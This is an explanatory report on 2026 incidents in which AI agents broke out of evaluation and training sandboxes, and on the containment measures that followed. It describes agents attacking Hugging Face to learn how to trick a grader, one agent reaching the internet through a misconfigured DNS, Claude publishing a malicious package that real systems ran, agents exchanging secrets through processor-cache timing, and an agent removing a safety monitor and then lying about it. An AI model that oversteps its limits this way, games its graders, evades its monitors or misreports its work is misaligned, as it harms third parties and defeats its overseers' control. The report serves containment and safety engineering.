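Some of the tasks may have been impossible. Wijk and colleagues cite an estimate by ExploitGym's creators that 30–40% of the target programs can't be exploited with the intended flaw. That would be about 270 to 360 tasks, compared with OpenAI's count of 198. If the estimate is right, models must have obtained correct flags for at least 70 impossible tasks in some other way, and OpenAI's count understates how many agents had no legitimate way to succeed.

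In May, the pressure had come from more ordinary mistakes. The spreadsheet task was impossible because the sandbox blocked Google Drive, and the protein task because a file was missing. In the spreadsheet task, the network rule meant to contain the agent also gave it a reason to look for a way out. Amazon's practice of running each reference solution under the job's own network settings should catch many tasks like these before training, but it wouldn't help with ExploitGym tasks that have no known solution.

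OpenAI says its agents rarely gave up, and describes the problem as difficult tasks without a safe exit. An agent that correctly reported an impossible task would have scored no better than one that submitted nonsense. Some agents refused to join the attack on ethical grounds, but Wijk and colleagues found that such concerns rarely limited what agents did. Of the agents active on the board when the attack began, more than 90% took part.

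### What the agents wanted

In its July statement, OpenAI said that the agents broke into Hugging Face to obtain test solutions. Fortune (2026) gave the same explanation a week later. OpenAI's technical report still says that the agents were trying to cheat by finding the solutions online.

Wijk and colleagues dispute the main motive. They found that within hours of setting up the July message board, agents had worked out how to produce the flag for any task from public information about the benchmark, because the flags depended on a default value that the agents could look up. SplitBench avoids this weakness by keeping its random seed secret. The boundary between agent and grader had therefore failed before the attack on Hugging Face began, and the agents already had the expected answers.

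But they had also read ExploitGym's paper, which says that a correct flag counts only if the agent used the intended flaw. They concluded that the grader would inspect their work and reject a flag obtained any other way. According to Wijk and colleagues, the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the grader worked so that they could trick it.

The researchers had AI models analyse 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. For about 60, the main motive was to understand or reach the grader, and for about 30 it was to find solutions or records of other agents' attempts. Most were interested in both, and a record of an earlier attempt could serve either purpose.

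These figures are approximate because Wijk and colleagues didn't have time to check the classifications in detail and relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the incident. OpenAI also set the scope of the investigation and could redact the report. Still, their explanation fits the events better, because an agent that already has the answer doesn't need to steal it. OpenAI's summary of the incident partly supports their explanation. OpenAI describes looking up solutions as a primary driver, but also says most agents already had the correct flag and continued because they thought it wouldn't be enough.

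The difference affects which safeguards would have helped. Hiding solutions better on Hugging Face would have done little to stop agents trying to learn how the grader worked. Using a secret value to generate the flags would have kept those agents from getting the answers, but agents with impossible tasks would still have had a reason to look for another way to pass.

There is also some doubt about what the agents were allowed to do. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, notes that OpenAI hasn't published the prompt. Wijk and colleagues report that the instructions clearly told agents to use only the intended flaw, and that agents often acknowledged in their reasoning that attacking Hugging Face was out of scope. These instructions, like the rule that agents should work separately, worked only if the agents followed them.

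The grader that OpenAI actually used didn't check how an agent had obtained its flag. The agents could have submitted the flags they had worked out on the first night and received full marks.

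## Rebuilding containment after failure: OpenAI from July to November 2026

After the break-in at Hugging Face, OpenAI barred its most advanced models from research-cluster jobs that could execute code or use tools with a route to the internet. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), which OpenAI published on August 18, explains that the company soon restored a more limited way to run code, then examined each type of job before letting it resume. By November, OpenAI had rebuilt its sandboxes, networks and shared services. In the meantime, another agent had got onto the internet, and the company had begun training its most advanced models without a live connection.

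### A design that expects break-ins

The new design assumes that an agent will sometimes take over a sandbox, a service or a whole machine, perhaps through an unknown flaw. According to OpenAI's technical report, no single such failure should give the agent access to the internet or to other internal systems. The July setup didn't meet this standard, because an agent that controlled the package server could reach the internet.

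High-risk or untrusted code must now run in a virtual machine, which has its own kernel, instead of the containers that agents escaped in July through a flaw in the host's kernel. The August post also applies this rule to ordinary software that a model's output could compromise. For example, a program that opens an agent's spreadsheet to grade it might be vulnerable to a malformed file, much as SplitBench's early Oracle was vulnerable to a huge number.

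Two separate sets of network controls now limit where this code can connect, one at the sandbox and one around the whole cluster. The cluster controls also cover shared services, so if an agent took over a package server, as happened in July, the server should be unable to reach the internet. OpenAI lists cloud infrastructure and private network links as other possible ways around the controls. In August it still allowed some lower-risk jobs to fetch live pages through the web cache, after reviewing each case.

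OpenAI has also reduced standing privileges, which are rights that an account holds even when its current job doesn't need them. For example, the package server's shared credential came with the right to store files. OpenAI doesn't say how far the reductions go. They matter because a stolen password that expires with one job is much less useful than one that keeps working across a cluster.

Agents had used the package server both to exchange messages and to get out of the sandbox, so OpenAI has removed some shared services and is isolating, restricting or replacing others. Removing a service is the safest choice because agents can no longer relay anything through it. But some services, such as the one that checks logins, are hard to do without.

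Sandboxes and services should also be unable to change their own boundaries. In July agents gained administrator access to a research cluster, and someone with that access can often rewrite the cluster's network rules. OpenAI therefore enforces its rules at gateways and independent firewalls, and uses further controls to stop a compromised service from opening new routes. Amazon applies the same principle inside a single sandbox with its network guards.

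### When an alert should stop the work

After an alert on June 27, staff traced suspicious traffic to the agents and let the evaluation continue. Stronger containment wouldn't have changed that decision. The August rules changed the default from continuing to pausing. Teams that receive a top-priority alert now have 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm, and if they can't do so conclusively, they are expected to pause the activity.

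The alerts come from several stages of monitoring. Small detectors check the model's internal activity for every token it generates and pass possible problems to automated investigators, which use more computing power and examine the whole sequence of actions. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of the system detecting a possible problem. It says the current monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before agents broke into Hugging Face.

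That estimate benefits from hindsight, since OpenAI already knew what the monitors should find. In September they faced a case nobody had prepared for.

### The escape of September 20

An agent in training had to identify the author of a blog post from a few clues. According to Diario TI's *OpenAI aísla de Internet el entrenamiento de sus modelos más avanzados*, the search tool gave it nothing useful, and its attempts to contact search engines directly failed. It then found a gap in the environment's domain name system (DNS), which turns website names into numerical addresses. OpenAI had misconfigured the DNS, so it forwarded some requests to the outside world.

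The network policy had failed, and the agent used the gap to reach a public chatbot over a limited connection. The Straits Times' *OpenAI sandbox failure allows AI agent to gain internet access*, which draws on OpenAI's post of September 25, reports at least 20 queries, including one for the capital of France. There are no reports that the agent changed anything there. As in July, access came through a shared service with a connection that its users lacked, but this time a configuration error was enough.

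DonanımHaber's *Durum ciddi* gives the times from OpenAI's account.

| Time | Event | Minutes since the first outside reply |
|---|---|---|
| 09:50 | The agent gets a reply from outside | 0 |
| 10:02 | Monitoring raises a top-priority alert | 12 |
| 10:05 | A human reviewer acknowledges it | 15 |
| 12:34 | The run ends | 164 |

The run should have stopped automatically, but it continued until someone stopped it by hand. About 91% of the 164 minutes passed after a person acknowledged the alert. If the 30 minutes for ruling out a false alarm began at that point, the team should have paused the run by 10:35, but it ran for two more hours.

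The monitors therefore worked well in September, and the failure came afterward. This was somewhat better than in the spring, when agents used the package server to reach the internet for almost six weeks. But a malicious agent could have done a great deal of damage in two and a half hours.

OpenAI added blocks at two independent layers and restricted DNS lookups to approved names and request types. It also paused training with tools on its most capable models and decided not to resume training the model involved. Whatever the reason, that decision avoids a problem left over from July, when rebuilding the server couldn't remove what the models had already learned.

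### An offline world with some connections left

Training resumed on October 1. Three weeks later, OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* described the "offline world" where its agents now practise, a large collection of web pages that the company has saved and indexed. This offline world already existed in September, and the DNS gap was a way out of it. According to Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*, agents still have browsers, programming environments and tools for operating a computer, but they can communicate only with agents they have permission to contact. OpenAI considers the live internet unnecessary for training and most evaluations.

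As the September task illustrates, an agent in an offline world can't succeed honestly if the saved pages don't contain the answer, which gives it more reason to look for a way out. Saving more pages reduces the problem, but a designer would also need to check that each task can be solved with the pages available, as Amazon does with its reference solutions.

The agents aren't allowed to reach the internet, but some of the systems around them still have outside connections. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes perimeters that cut the whole cluster off from the internet. But Diario TI notes that OpenAI needs some outside connections to operate and monitor its experiments, and Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* says they are kept for measurements, logs and logins.

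OpenAI tested these links by having teams of agents, running on its best hacking models, attack isolated copies of its infrastructure. The agents had the source code and configuration details, and were given goals such as reaching an outside server, crossing an internal boundary or passing information to an agent they weren't supposed to contact. Business Standard quotes OpenAI as saying that the agents found vulnerabilities in "almost every one" of the remaining services, each of which gave them limited internet access.

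The agents also broke out of virtual machines, which were meant to improve on July's containers. They discovered flaws in widely used software, including one in the compression library Brotli that affected Node.js, Bun and Envoy. OpenAI reported the flaws it found and has fixed many of them, but Diario TI adds that outside evaluators haven't verified all the fixes.

In another test, agents on separate virtual machines exchanged secrets without a network connection by using the timing of the processor's cache, a small, fast memory that programs on the same chip can share. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI goes offline; agents still talk via CPU cache* reports that OpenAI responded by adding checks for this kind of communication to its monitoring. The boundary between neighbouring sandboxes had failed, though the secrets were artificial and the channel led only to another agent. In training, such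 a leak could still spoil scores. Placing agents on different physical machines would remove the shared cache, but fewer sandboxes would fit on each machine.

According to OpenAI's summary, reproduced in ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents* (2026), the agents found no route to the internet that they could easily exploit while hiding their activity from the monitors. This does not rule out routes that were hard to use or that the monitors would have detected. In September, an agent stayed online for two and a half hours after the monitors detected it. Containment therefore depends on OpenAI being able to stop a run quickly.

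### Halting a job within 35 seconds

In November OpenAI introduced Control Room, a central service that can stop any research job from getting further output from a model. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) explains how it works. When a researcher starts a job, the job's code requests a unique ID from Control Room. Each time the job needs a model to generate something, it sends the ID to the inference engine, the program that runs the model. The engine checks with Control Room that the job still has permission. To stop the job, a monitoring system sends the job's ID to Control Room, and the engine refuses all later requests from that job.

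OpenAI put the check in the inference engine because research code is scattered across many teams and changes constantly, while the engines have a few uniform code paths. OpenSSH's designers made a similar choice when they confined the critical operations to a small program. The location also helps because an agent that has taken over its sandbox, and even its host, still needs the inference engine to generate its next action.

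The delay of up to 35 seconds comes from storing recent permissions so that the engines don't overload Control Room. Saltzer and Schroeder warned about this kind of shortcut. OpenAI is trying to eliminate the delay.

The 35 seconds start only when a person or a monitor orders the stop. The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель* reports that a second model monitors the training of every frontier model and can order the stop itself. If it had done so at 10:02 on September 20, the run would have stopped generating by 10:03, about 13 minutes after the first outside reply. If the reviewers had taken their full 30 minutes from 10:05 and then ordered the stop, the run would have stopped shortly before 10:36.

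A stop order may also leave the research process running without the model, according to CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research*. A program the agent had already started in its sandbox might then keep running too, unless the control plane deleted the sandbox. CIOL notes that OpenAI hasn't published how often it uses Control Room or how many stops are false alarms.

If Control Room breaks down, the engines refuse every request. This design, known as failing closed, prevents an attacker from escaping control by crashing the service, but it also means one fault could halt research across the company. The Insider reports that the design already applied to frontier research when OpenAI announced the system, with the remaining research due to follow within days. OpenAI also checks continually for models running outside the system, where a stop order wouldn't affect them.

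Every job that runs a model as an agent must also have an approved safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the risks are acceptable, like those used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* says that structured safety documentation should be a condition for continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run, but treats the full rigour of those industries as a goal. The evidence now includes OpenAI's large-scale attack tests. These could show that a network has no easy way out, which a statement from the team that configured it could not do because it would only show what the team intended.

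### Access that nobody meant to give

Anthropic learned from its own cybersecurity evaluations how far configuration can differ from intention. *“The AI Escaped” Is Four Different Stories* (Miner, 2026), an analysis for school technology departments, summarizes Anthropic's July 30 report on 141,006 runs in which its model Claude could have obtained internet access. In six of those runs, Claude reached production systems belonging to three real organizations.

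Claude's instructions stated that it had no internet access, but the machines did have it because of a misconfiguration at Irregular, the company that helped run the evaluations, and a misunderstanding between Irregular and Anthropic. The access policy permitted more than Anthropic thought, so Claude didn't have to break any isolation mechanism. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) therefore doesn't count these cases as technical escapes. In one incident, Claude published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry for Python software, and 15 real systems downloaded and ran it within about an hour.

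The incidents were rare, occurring in six of 141,006 runs (about one in 23,500), even though the network was open. But the false instruction may have made them more likely. An agent that believes it is offline has good reason to think that any company it can reach is part of the exercise. An error in the network settings can therefore also weaken the agent's restraint, because the agent relies on the same wrong description as its operators. That doesn't excuse all of Claude's behaviour, because in one incident it eventually recognized that a system was real and didn't stop.

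Anthropic paused its cybersecurity evaluations on July 23 and committed to verifying every internet path before running one. A simple test would probably have revealed this fault, just as Amazon's check exposed the six sandboxes with a false label. A program inside the environment could have tried to contact an outside address, and it would have succeeded. The same test would have missed the opening in OpenAI's package server.

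Meta had a similar case. According to *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (Rep. Lieu's office, 2026), one of Meta's models in development reached the internet and hacked a third party's system after an independent testing company misconfigured the environment. When two companies share responsibility for securing an environment, each may assume that the other has done it.

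### What extra layers add

OpenAI's own tests showed that each of its layers can fail. The argument for having several is that an agent must get through all of them. If each layer misses one attack in 100 and the failures are independent, two layers will both miss one attack in 10,000, and three layers will all miss one in a million.

In practice, some events disable several layers together. Let p be the chance that a layer fails for reasons of its own, n the number of layers, and c the chance of a common cause that defeats all of them. The chance that an attack gets through is then

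P = c + (1 − c)pⁿ

The table uses p = 0.01 and compares fully independent layers with layers that share a common cause in one attack out of 1,000. All these figures are illustrative.

| Layers | Attacks that succeed, no common cause | Attacks that succeed, with a common cause |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 91 |
| 2 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 909 |
| 3 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 999 |

Going from one layer to three makes a successful attack 10,000 times less likely if the layers have no common cause of failure, but only about 11 times less likely if they do. When there is a common cause, the third layer adds almost nothing. An engineer with two good layers would do better to look for a shared cause of failure than to build another layer.

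OpenAI's incidents suggest several possible causes that could make separate layers of containment fail together. The Brotli flaw affected three separate programs, so two layers could both have it even if different teams had built them. An administrator's credential could switch off both the sandbox's network rules and the cluster's, which is a good reason to keep workloads from altering their own boundaries. At Anthropic, the common cause was a mistaken belief that the machines were offline. If the same people had configured a second firewall under that belief, it might have had the same gap.

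DeepSeek's platform handles about three million sandboxes a day, so even a rare fault could occur daily. If one in a million sandboxes had a fault that gave its agent internet access, a rate assumed for illustration, there would be three such sandboxes on an average day. The chance of at least one that day would be about 95% (1 − (1 − 0.000001)^3,000,000). To average fewer than one a year, the fault rate would have to be below about one in 1.1 billion.

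At that scale an operator has to expect some failures, so how long they last matters. If each of the three faults lasted as long as September's, agents would have about eight hours of unintended internet access a day. If a monitor raised the alarm after 12 minutes and Control Room stopped the job 35 seconds later, the total would be about 38 minutes.

These calculations underestimate the risk of escape because they assume that faults are random. An agent looking for a way out tries one possible weakness after another, and in July the agents that found a weakness told the rest.

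### Can a sandbox be enough?

Ten days after the September escape, Matthew Green, a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University, published a blog post titled *Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?* (Green, 2026). In it, he describes himself as mostly a referee of other people's arguments. He starts from incidents that involved both sophisticated attacks through unknown flaws and plain neglect. For example, when OpenAI rebuilt its package server in July, it left a weeks-old, publicly known flaw in the Linux kernel unpatched.

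The agents got out through a shared credential, an unpatched kernel, a misconfigured lookup service and a testing partner's mistake. A careful operator could have avoided all of these, which is the best evidence that sandboxing could work. In IT Brew's *OpenAI’s cutting-edge models broke free of their sandbox—and caused chaos*, Rafe Pilling of the security company Sophos says such tests belong in a completely air-gapped environment, one with no connection to the internet. Colin Shea-Blymyer, a researcher at Georgetown University, attributes the July incident to OpenAI being "maybe a little sloppy" with its evaluations.

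Unlike any other safeguard, an air gap also blocks ordinary network traffic however capable the model is. Filters, monitors and virtual machines have to withstand whatever the model thinks of, so they need to improve as models do. An air gap works whatever the model wants, which is useful during training, when developers know least about the model's goals.

The opposing case starts from what training requires. A security engineer at OpenAI, who posts anonymously, wrote in September that nearly every post he made drew five to ten comments telling the company to unplug its models. He thought these comments showed how little the public knew about the work. Training draws on many tools and resources, and thousands of researchers constantly build, change and test the environments. Each change can open a gap, and a single gap may be enough for containment to fail. OpenAI's attack tests later supported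 his view by finding vulnerabilities in nearly every service the company had kept for good operational reasons.

Stronger virtual machines alone can't guarantee containment. According to the technology news site The Stack, microVMs make an escape much harder but not impossible, and in July the weak point was the package server that the agents were allowed to use.

Another problem is that the agent's work eventually has to leave the sandbox. In July 2026 the security company Pillar Security published weaknesses in four coding tools, including Cursor and OpenAI's Codex. As Miner explains, in every case the agent stayed inside its sandbox but wrote something that a trusted program outside later ran, so the agent's instructions took effect on the user's machine. These were researchers' findings rather than incidents, and Cursor has fixed its flaw. An air gap wouldn't have helped, because people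 use these tools to bring the agent's work into their own projects.

The two sides are partly discussing different situations. For a hacking test with a fixed set of files, Pilling is probably right. A full air gap would have kept both the July agents and Claude off the internet. OpenAI's current frontier training is only approximately offline, and it relies on filters, patches and monitors that a more capable model might defeat. No sandbox can guarantee how a model will behave after its release, when customers give it access to their email and code.

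### The price of disconnecting

OpenAI could get closer to a true air gap, but people would still have to operate the machines. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, told Fortune that disconnecting AI data centres would in effect mean moving research teams into them, in Iowa or elsewhere. He doubted that the safety benefit would justify the burden for a company acting alone. Acting alone may be less of a concern now, because Anthropic had begun limiting its newest models' access to the live internet two weeks before OpenAI announced its own policy.

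OpenAI says the stricter security has already brought "great cost and delays" to its research. The two-week pause in August and the pause from September 20 to October 1 total about 25 days, but many jobs waited longer. In mid-August, OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold, and a significant number of jobs involving its Astra model couldn't resume until engineers had moved them to the new environments. OpenAI moved safety and alignment work first, which limited the disruption to the research most likely to help.

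OpenAI estimates that ongoing monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the model output it checks, so a job that needed 1,000 processors to run its agents would need roughly another 200 to monitor them. The figure varies widely between jobs and excludes the attack tests, for which the company has reserved what it calls "substantial" computing power without giving a number.

These burdens fall on every job, including the great majority in which no agent misbehaves. An agent that didn't try to cross boundaries would be easier to contain, and also safer after it left the sandbox.

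### The model's own restraint

Some of this restraint can come from a model's instructions. After the July incident, OpenAI built a test of how often a model attacks systems outside the scope of its task. In preliminary experiments, the instructions and surrounding software from Codex, OpenAI's coding product, could reduce that rate to less than 1% of the rate with the plainer instructions OpenAI normally uses for research models. The agents in the July incident had worked without these production safeguards, partly because OpenAI wanted to measure the most they could do.

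This restraint is easy to add to an ordinary job but hard to rely on during training, because training is still shaping it. In November OpenAI said it relies more on sandboxes and monitoring at that stage, and more on the model's own behaviour as the model gains wider access after training. This order makes sense because a model rewarded in training for crossing boundaries could lose its restraint just when the boundaries are under the most pressure.

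In the layered calculation, a model's good behaviour would count as another layer. But every copy of the model has the same parameters, so a bad habit learned in training can appear in thousands of sandboxes at once, making it a common cause of failure.

Using a second model as a monitor helps only if the first one can't interfere with it. The Vanguard USA describes a case from OpenAI's internal coding work in which an agent running on GPT-6 Astra removed a safety monitor and then lied about it. The boundary between the agent and the system that was supposed to report on it had failed.
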